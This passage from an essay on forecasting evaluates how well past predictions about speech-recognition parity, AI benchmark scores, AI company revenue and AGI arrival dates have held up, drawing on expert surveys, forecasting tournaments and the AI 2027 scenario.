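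Stolcke and Droppo, two of the Microsoft researchers, replied in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that human accuracy depends on how much effort people make. They noted that IBM's transcribers had listened to the recordings roughly 12 to 18 times in total. More transcribers, or a chance to confer, would lower the human error rate further. IBM's transcribers could also hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's heard isolated segments, which may explain the large gap on CallHome.

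IBM's other objection was that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appeared in the training data, so a machine might have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo compared error rates for the four who didn't. The machine's rate was higher for those four, at 7.5% compared with 5.9%, but the human rate rose by almost the same amount, from 6.0% to 7.7%. The four were probably just harder to understand, though four speakers are too few to rule out an advantage from the training data.

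They also ran a game at a 2017 conference in which visitors saw a human and a machine transcript of the same words and guessed which was which. The visitors, most of whom had some background in speech processing, were right in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly better than chance. The human transcribers and the machine made similar mistakes, except that the machine often confused "uh", which speakers use to keep their turn, with "uh-huh", which invites the other person to continue.

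The Microsoft team later softened its paper's title to *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* and wrote that such systems were "approximating human parity". Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the same transcripts in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* and confirmed that the overall error rates did not differ significantly, though people tended to miss words and the machine to mishear them. They suggested that a machine may need to transcribe speech better than people do to converse as well as a person, because listeners respond to small words such as "uh-huh" that transcribers leave out.

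That year Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2021) claimed to have gone beyond parity in *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*. But systems that do well on clean, familiar recordings may still do poorly on others. Mansfield and colleagues cite a study of several leading systems in which error rates averaged over 80% higher for Black speakers than for white speakers. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people were better at picking out licence plate numbers from damaged radio audio than Google's recogniser and two versions of Whisper, another widely used system. Studies reviewed in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* also found that automatic captions are still too inaccurate to give deaf and hard-of-hearing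 readers full access to speech.

### Whether the transcription forecasts improved

If IBM's 2017 result on Switchboard counts as arrival, the oldest forecast was the best.

| Survey | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Error | Forecast wait as a multiple of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 23 years | 20 years | 3 years too late | 1.2 |
| 2003 | 27 years | 14 years | 13 years too late | 1.9 |
| 2009 | 26 years | 8 years | 18 years too late | 3.3 |
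| 2015 | 15 years | 2 years | 13 years too late | 7.5 |

The relative error grew with every survey, and even the absolute error was larger two years before the event than twenty years before it. The short-notice view predicts this pattern. But someone who requires parity on noisy recordings and all accents would say that the milestone had not arrived by 2025. By that standard, the 1997 forecast was at least five years too early, and nobody can yet score the others. The respondents seem to have used a demanding standard, since their median forecast in 2021 was still 2030.

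In 2015, extrapolating from measured error rates would have given a much earlier date. Moore's timeline lists a Microsoft error rate of 18.5% on Switchboard in August 2011, using deep neural networks, and a rate of 8% announced by Google and IBM in May 2015. That is a fall of about 20% a year. At this pace, the rate would have reached 5.9%, Microsoft's later measure of the human error rate, in September 2016, a month before the parity claim. A forecaster in 2015 would more likely have used 4%, then the most widely cited human error rate, which gives a date of mid-2018. Both dates are rough, because the 2011 and 2015 error rates may come from different recordings, but they are more than a decade earlier than the respondents' 2030.

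The trend would have been little help for prediction before 2011. Moore estimated that recognisers had been improving very slowly overall, and researchers at a 2003 conference generally agreed that existing methods were nearing their limits. As in Go, a new method broke the old trend, and the new trend gave a few years' warning.

In January 2016 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said that speech recognition would match people within three years. Nine months later, he was among the researchers who claimed that it had. He had also predicted in 2015 that machines would translate speech as well as a human by 2020, but respondents to the 2021 survey gave a median date of 2036 for a similar statement.

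### Kurzweil's speech predictions

Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted the computer chess victory to within about a year, did much worse on speech. Six of the statements Moore added in 2003 came from Kurzweil's books. Their predicted dates had all passed by 2021, but the median respondent thought none of the six had come true.

| Statement | Kurzweil's date | 2003 median | 2021 median |
|---|---|---|---|
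| People create most text by speech recognition | 2009 | 2100 | 2050 |
| Intelligent machines answer telephones and question callers | 2000s | 2015 | 2030 |
| Most routine business is with a virtual person | 2009 | 2043 | 2070 |
| Telephones translate between callers | 2000s | 2030 | 2034 |
| Most computing is by gesture and conversation | 2019 | 2053 | 2050 |
| Pocket listening machines are common among people with hearing loss | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 |

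Most of these statements depend on what people choose to use. A chess rating measures what Kurzweil was forecasting, but a recogniser's error rate can't show whether office workers would rather speak than type. Moore's timeline mentions a 2016 Stanford study in which speech recognition outperformed people at typing, and another study that year in which only 3% of iPhone owners were comfortable using Siri in public.

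It is harder to judge when the translating telephone arrived, because the statement doesn't specify how good the translation must be. Microsoft launched Skype Translator in December 2014. If that counts, Kurzweil was about five years too early and the 2003 respondents were about 16 years too late.

Like Kurzweil, Bill Gates predicted a quick switch to speech. He said in 2008 that Microsoft expected people to do more internet searches by speech than by typing within five years. In 2015, two years after that deadline, 44% of respondents thought speech would never replace text-based web search.

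### Products and capabilities

These results suggest that experts expect everyday products too early and technical capabilities too late. The first claim is well supported. In 1997 respondents expected six kinds of product by 2010: dictation on most new PCs, speech input for automated phone lines, automatic television captions, voice recognition at home, airline booking by voice, and voice control in cars. All six forecasts were at least seven years too early, even if we count dictation as arriving when Microsoft built speech recognition into Windows Vista in 2007. According to the median answers in 2021, captions, airline booking and voice control in cars had still not arrived.

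Airline booking shows how a forecast can fail even when the technology improves. The expected date for this milestone moved from 2007 in the first survey to 2032 in the fourth, and the share of respondents who said "never" rose from 5% to 41%. Several explained that people could now book more easily on the web. Many also commented that speech technology might become available for a task but go unused because something else worked better or offered more privacy.

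The evidence that experts expect capabilities to arrive later than they actually do is weaker. It depends on accepting Switchboard as a fair test of transcription and on assuming that most recognisers have dropped hidden Markov models. The phone conversation would be a third case only if a machine could already pass.

Lead time could also explain part of the pattern. Respondents in 1997 expected the six products in 3 to 13 years but the two capabilities in 23 and 53 years. A forecast can't be too late by more than its lead time. Even if experts judged products and capabilities equally well, the forecasts that were too late by the most years would probably be about capabilities.

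One pair of statements, which had the same lead time and relied on the same underlying technology, avoids this problem. In 1997, respondents gave a median date of 2020 both for transcription as accurate as an average human's and for automatic transcription of public proceedings, such as those of courts and parliaments. Machines reached average human accuracy on Switchboard three years before that date, but in 2021 respondents still thought that automatic transcription of public proceedings was nine years away. This supports the split, but it is only one pair, and it compares a laboratory result with routine use.

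Respondents in 2003 had also expected the two events in a different order: they predicted automatic transcripts of public proceedings for 2020 and human-level accuracy for 2030. They apparently thought courts and parliaments would accept machines that made more mistakes than people.

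## How forecasts of AI milestones have scored

The speech surveys followed a single technology, but since 2016 researchers have also collected forecasts of dozens of AI achievements, many of which can now be scored. Most forecasts of AI test scores made several years ahead have been too low. Some forecasters have expected too much, however, and forecasts made only a year ahead have often been close.

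### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. For each task, they estimated how many years away a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of feasibility was. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year, should it choose to.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He counted only tasks that someone had publicly achieved, because outsiders can't tell what a lab could do if it tried. The survey's definition of "feasible" gave a lab a year to achieve a task, so he compared his count with what the researchers had expected to be feasible after five and a half years. He estimated that they had expected about nine tasks, and he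 judged that ten were feasible, with a 90% range of seven to fifteen.

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the researchers' forecasts. The score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so their dates were not strongly biased towards too early or too late.

The next table groups the tasks by the probability he used for each after rounding.

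| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

AI achieved a quarter of the tasks in the 10% group, and the rounding is much of the reason the researchers look too cautious there. Drawing straight lines between the stated points instead raises the expected number of achievements from 6.8 to 9.2, close to the actual ten. The Brier score hardly changes, at 0.22.

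The researchers were right about the overall pace of progress, but there is less evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random once and got a score of 0.31, which is worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. About one in nine shuffles would score at least as well as the real forecasts. Someone who gave every task a 29% chance, the researchers' average, would have scored 0.22. Levermore thought AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

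The answers also depended on the wording. Researchers gave a median answer of ten years when asked how soon AI would have a 50% chance of creating a top-forty song, but a median probability of 27.5% when asked how likely it was to do so within ten years. Levermore scored only answers to the first kind of question.

### Disputed gradings

Levermore first scored the researchers at 0.19. Two days after publishing that result, he reversed two of his gradings, which changed the score to 0.21. Some copies of his analysis still give 0.19.

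The first was whether AI could beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II at least half the time, using only video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions, and it didn't play from video of the screen. One reader argued that DeepMind had deliberately limited how fast AlphaStar could act, so an unrestricted version might already have beaten the champions. Levermore had initially counted the task as achieved, but then decided that it wasn't.

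The second was whether AI could concisely explain a machine's moves in a computer game. Levermore thought it couldn't until he played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well. A reader who tried chess also got good explanations, until ChatGPT began making illegal moves. A stricter judge might still object that a fluent explanation may not give the real reason for a move.

The two changes left the count at ten, but only one affected the Brier score. The researchers had given StarCraft a 50% chance, so its penalty was 0.25 whether or not it happened. Levermore had rounded the chance for explaining moves down to 10%, so that task's penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 tasks, this change added 0.025 to the score.

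The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, accepted Levermore's ten achievements and added an eleventh, writing a good essay for a high-school history class. He dated this to 2023, exactly the year the median researcher had given, so the forecast had no date error. Levermore's method would still count it as a bad miss, raising the Brier score to 0.24, because Levermore had rounded the probability down to 10%.

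Alexander counted six dates as too early and six as too late. His table appears to contain eight that were too early, but three of those were wrong by a year or less. Only one task, beating the best human players of Angry Birds, fell outside the range between the researchers' 10% and 90% dates. They had been 90% sure that AI would do this by about 2022.

The survey is a much harder test in 2026, because 28 of the 32 median dates have now passed. Linear interpolation between the researchers' stated points gives 18 or 19 expected achievements by this year. The clearest change since 2023 is in mathematics. In 2016 the median date for proving theorems good enough for a top journal was 2066, but de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that language models can now solve important open problems. The researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam competitors in 2051, which also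 looks far too late after DeepMind's Olympiad gold in 2025.

Other gradings are still uncertain. Levermore and Alexander both counted transcription as achieved by early 2023, but the task required a variety of accents, and the dispute over human parity showed that results depend heavily on the recordings used.

### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions. Of the 740 researchers who answered, only 45 had taken part in 2016. Alexander found that AI had mastered nine tasks earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none later.

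The timing of his check explains part of this. He graded the answers about a year after the survey, before any of the median dates had passed, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. But eight of the nine tasks had arrived before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance of arriving. If the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should have arrived that soon.

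Some of the tasks were already done when the researchers answered. An AI system had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that level of play was 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT achieved five more tasks that the researchers had expected to take four, five, five, nine and ten years. Because a single system achieved all five, the five forecasts count as roughly one error.

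The order of the forecasts wasn't very informative either. The correlation between the tasks researchers expected soonest and those that AI achieved was only 0.1 to 0.2. They again expected Angry Birds first, and AI still hadn't mastered it when Alexander wrote.

Alexander suspects that researchers choose a number of years because it sounds reasonable. They might say six years, for example, for a problem that seems hard but solvable, whatever year they are asked. If so, the 2016 group could have been right by luck, because many of the tasks happened to take AI about as long as sounded reasonable.

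Comparing the two surveys gives this explanation some support. Between 2016 and 2022, the median task's predicted date moved three years later. That is a slope of −0.5, halfway between predicting a fixed date (−1) and predicting a fixed number of years away (0). But the predicted dates for theorems and the Putnam moved 29 and 24 years earlier, so researchers were also responding to evidence. It is also reasonable to move a date somewhat later when a task hasn't been achieved yet.

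Alexander graded two milestones inconsistently. He counted transcription and turning a video into a 3D model as achieved when he graded the 2016 survey, but as unachieved when he graded the 2022 one. Counting both as achieved would raise the number of early arrivals in the 2022 survey from nine to eleven.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

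The next table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that later happened. MATH is a test of competition mathematics, MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
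| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists. Both are much worse than the score from always saying 50%. However, all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they aren't independent evidence.

Both groups underestimated the cost of hydrogen and overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The specialists' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on AI but further off on both climate questions.

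Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Both groups did much better than members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extrapolated the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline, and none that they beat the trend baseline. This supports the trend view, although the slow-moving questions favoured both baselines.

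The institute also hoped to learn whose long-term views to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100, including risks from AI. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. More questions resolve in 2030, when the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different long-term views.

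### Forecasts made one year ahead

Forecasts with shorter lead times have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people's predictions about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they expected faster progress than most researchers did.

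| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
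| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. These forecasts were clearly better than those in the 2022 tournament, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the shorter lead time, because they were made by different people who already expected fast progress.

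The SWE-bench forecast may have been too high partly because of faults in the test. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had limited the scores, but OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the total, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

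The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The starting figure in the survey was several months old, but this explains only part of the error. The three companies probably had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold. But people expected public concern to change far more than it did.

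Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast was 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always forecasting 50%. But three questions are too few to show how good the forecasters were, especially when OpenAI both sets the ratings and can change the rules. It removed a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended.

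The annual State of AI Report has a longer record of one-year forecasts. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, its authors graded 33 as successes, 13 as partial successes and 23 as failures. The 48% success rate is hard to interpret without probabilities or a baseline, and the authors were grading their own predictions.

Forecasting websites give probabilities, which makes their forecasts easier to score. Alexander describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. They beat it by 0.88 points on AI questions and 1.25 points on all questions, so the AI forecasts were informative, but apparently less so than usual.

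A much larger study of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms found that forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened across 12 subject areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). But it found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas. The forecasts were made anywhere from hours to years ahead, so the overall match doesn't show that the long-range ones were good.

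### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month for a project known as LEAP. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies had warned was imminent. Few of the forecasts have come due, but two already look too low.

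In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problem set from the third quarter of 2025, which had only 15 hard problems. It solved five, while the experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. One reader pointed out that earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, so together they had already solved three. The test's problems change over time, and a model could score lower on a later set. Even so, the institute will count the 33%, so the forecast for 2026 was much too low.

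The second forecast concerned METR's 80% time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was an hour and a half. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

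The experts seem to have expected progress to slow sharply. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes 1.4 doublings. Even at the slower of METR's two doubling times, about 196 days, the horizon would reach eight hours in nine months, in early 2027. The experts could still be right if the trend breaks, but they would have needed a reason to expect a break within months.

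For some LEAP questions, panellists predict what a group of people will later judge to be true rather than what they expect to happen, so the results depend on how the questions are understood. The institute corrected one of its first reports after readers found a related error, according to a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The coding score and time horizon forecasts avoid this problem because anyone can compare them with published results.

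### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described much faster progress than LEAP's experts expected. In it, AI takes over all coding at the leading company and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

For each measure, they calculated the actual pace of change relative to the scenario's. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, which is a third of the predicted pace.

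Overall, they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By July 2026 they had raised that estimate to nearer 75%. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, while most of the forecasts in the tournament and in LEAP underestimated it.

The overall figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, far below the predicted 85%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters' model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published graph predicted, and that graph contained an error.

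One of the lowest grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because the starting estimate was too high. The scenario came out before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project later lowered its early-2025 estimate, and thought AI was only about as useful at the end of 2025 as it had originally believed it was at the start of the year.

The result also depended on the averaging method. Averaging over categories, such as revenue and computing power, gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The authors used categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they didn't want it to count for nearly half the total.

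In the scenario, takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The group also expected growth in computing power and the number of researchers to slow, which moved the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

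This method assumes that the ratio of real to predicted progress will stay the same, but that ratio changed within months. The group revised its forecasts again because of the acceleration METR reported in November 2026. According to an exchange published by Second Thoughts, revenue moved further ahead of the scenario after the grading, and valuation roughly caught up.

Kokotajlo's earlier blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", written about four years before *AI 2027*, held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable account of what then happened. The post shows that someone could foresee much of the period years ahead, but people noticed it because it turned out well, so it can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

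### When AI would match the best forecasters

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. De Neufville reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled humans on its test, ForecastBench. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

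A separate Metaculus contest in the summer of 2026 gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The professionals still held the top four individual places, so AI had matched them as a team but hadn't clearly surpassed the best of them.

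| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The ForecastBench trend forecast was about right, which supports the trend view. But someone who followed only the Metaculus contest in mid-2025 would have seen the gap widening. It then almost disappeared within a year, which fits the short-notice view. Some of the variation may have come from using different questions each season, but the contrast shows that the warning people get can depend heavily on which measure they watch.

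LEAP's panellists also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report justified. Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI.

### Benchmarks as evidence about transformative AI

A benchmark result is evidence about when transformative AI will arrive only if the result is more likely under some arrival dates than others. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and a model then reaches a score that had a 60% chance if arrival is that soon and a 40% chance if it isn't. That estimate should rise to 39%. Five independent results of the same strength would raise it from 30% to 76%, but if all five come from the same improvement in language models,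 it should rise only to about 39%.

There are good reasons to think that benchmark surprises favour earlier dates. Many people base their long-range forecasts on a general sense of how fast AI is improving, so if they underestimated the pace over the last three years, they may also be underestimating it for the next twenty. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later, so the actual scores can provide some evidence about which group is right.

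The surprises extended beyond tests to revenue, which measures whether customers find AI worth paying for. Revenue grew faster than even these optimistic respondents expected, and it slightly exceeded the prediction in *AI 2027*, a scenario that predicted faster progress than occurred on most other measures.

On the other hand, people with early and late dates were about equally accurate in the survey for 2025. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant. This makes it hard to use benchmark forecasts to decide whose date to trust. The tournament also found that accuracy was unrelated to long-term views, but this is weaker evidence because those views concerned the size of risks rather than dates, and most of the questions weren't about AI.

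People can also expect the same benchmark results but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A major difference between them is how closely they think benchmark progress tracks progress toward AGI, so a high score that both expected would not settle their disagreement.

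RE-Bench shows why test scores may be only weakly connected to usefulness. By the end of 2025, the best AI system had scored 1.13 on five of its seven tasks, above the human experts' 1, but companies still needed human researchers. The tasks give quick feedback and have few parts running at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Companies also train their models to do well on popular tests, so scores can rise faster than usefulness.

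Alexander warns against using forecasters' poor record to justify a date one already prefers. People can cite the Olympiad to argue that AI will come soon, or *AI 2027* to argue that it will come late. He argues that forecasters have already tried to correct for their biases, so readers who adjust the dates on a hunch will probably make them less accurate.

His warning is weaker when forecasts keep missing in the same direction on similar questions. LEAP's experts, whose median date for AGI is 2050, made forecasts for a coding test and METR's time horizon that both proved too low within months. If their AGI date depends on slow progress on such tasks, they should move it earlier. Erdil has much less reason to change his date, because he doubts that mastering the tests would bring AGI much closer.

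## Whether forecasts of transformative AI have narrowed

Experts don't agree that AGI exists yet, so forecasts of its arrival can't be checked against an actual date. Nobody can therefore measure whether errors have shrunk as arrival approached, or whether anyone can tell a near arrival from a distant one. But researchers have collected forecasts many times since 2016, and these show whether the predicted date has stabilized, whether individual forecasters' ranges have narrowed, and whether experts have come to agree.

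### How the dates have moved

Katja Grace surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Each time, she asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Her team did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026. The median dates in the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

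| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

A straight line fitted to the years-away figures has a slope of about −3.0, whereas a fixed predicted date would give a slope of −1. The predicted date therefore moved earlier in this series, contrary to the view that it keeps receding.

But the fall was uneven. Between 2016 and 2022 the slope was −1.3, close to the −1 that a fixed date would produce. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the wait halved in about two years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, takes this as a sign that language models surprised the researchers as much as everyone else.

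Each survey also reached different people. For the fourth, Grace's team invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio notes that the sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The researchers responded in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect developments in AI in 2025 or 2026.

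Grace also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median answer moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023, as Sarma and colleagues report, and then to 2098. The puzzling gap between this date and the date for every task has narrowed from 105 years in 2022 to 56.

80,000 Hours points to another inconsistency in the 2023 answers. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI could do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. A machine that can do every task can do that job, so the 5% should have been about 25% or higher. These contradictions are a reason to trust the direction of the change more than any of the dates.

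The date in Grace's latest survey isn't new, either. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that, by about 2040 to 2050, machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is easier than doing every task better than people. Someone who compared only these two surveys would think the expected date had hardly moved in twelve years.

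The Metaculus forecast for AGI moved much further, then partly reversed. In 2020 the median was 50 years away. By early 2025 it was 2031, and by February 2026 it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In July 2026 it was October 2032. The question sets four conditions for AGI, including general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours considers them both too strict, because robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, and too lax, because a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

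Metaculus has a separate question on "weakly general AI", an easier milestone that leaves out robotics. Between August 2025 and July 2026, its median forecast moved from April 2027 to August 2028, so the expected wait grew from 20 months to 25.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved later and then earlier. When he started writing *AI 2027*, his median forecast for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote workers was 2027. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. The AI Futures Project then moved its dates earlier in April 2026, and slightly earlier again in August.

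Sarma and colleagues give the overall shift toward earlier dates more weight because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But these forecasters had all watched the same language models improve, and many read one another's forecasts, so the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used different information.

### Whether ranges have narrowed

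Forecasters can give a median only a few years away and still be very unsure of the date. Toby Ord's Forethought essay describes Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026. Kokotajlo gave 2028 as the most likely year but saw only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. For superintelligence, his range ran from 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

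Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years ahead. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

These ranges are very wide relative to the wait. The far end of Kokotajlo's range is at least 25 times as distant as the near end, and the far end of Ord's is 33 times as distant. If a forecaster knew only that a milestone had a constant yearly chance of arriving, the far end of their range would be 22 times as distant as the near end, whatever the half-life. By this measure, Kokotajlo and Ord claim to know slightly less about the timing than that forecaster.

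Ord thinks a policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when AGI would arrive. Ord admits that this conclusion undersells the forecast, but he prefers it to "4 years", which most people would take to mean three to five years.

It's hard to tell whether such ranges were once wider, because few people have published comparable ones over several years. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a distribution for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs. Ord reports that Kokotajlo has since moved his distribution later and Erdil has moved his earlier, but he doesn't compare their widths. Epoch AI published a collection of leading estimates in 2023, and every 80% range in it was at least 50 years wide.

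In early 2025, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2031. A year later, those dates had moved to 2029 and 2033, still four years apart.

Even when a forecaster's range narrows in years, she may not have learned much about timing. Suppose her range always runs from half her median wait to four times that wait. If her median is 50 years, the range is 25 to 200 years, a width of 175 years. If she changes her median to 5 years, the range becomes 2.5 to 20 years, a width of 17.5 years. She now expects AGI much sooner, but she is as uncertain as before relative to the wait.

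### Whether experts agree more

The heads of AI companies and the experts on the LEAP panel still give dates that are decades apart.

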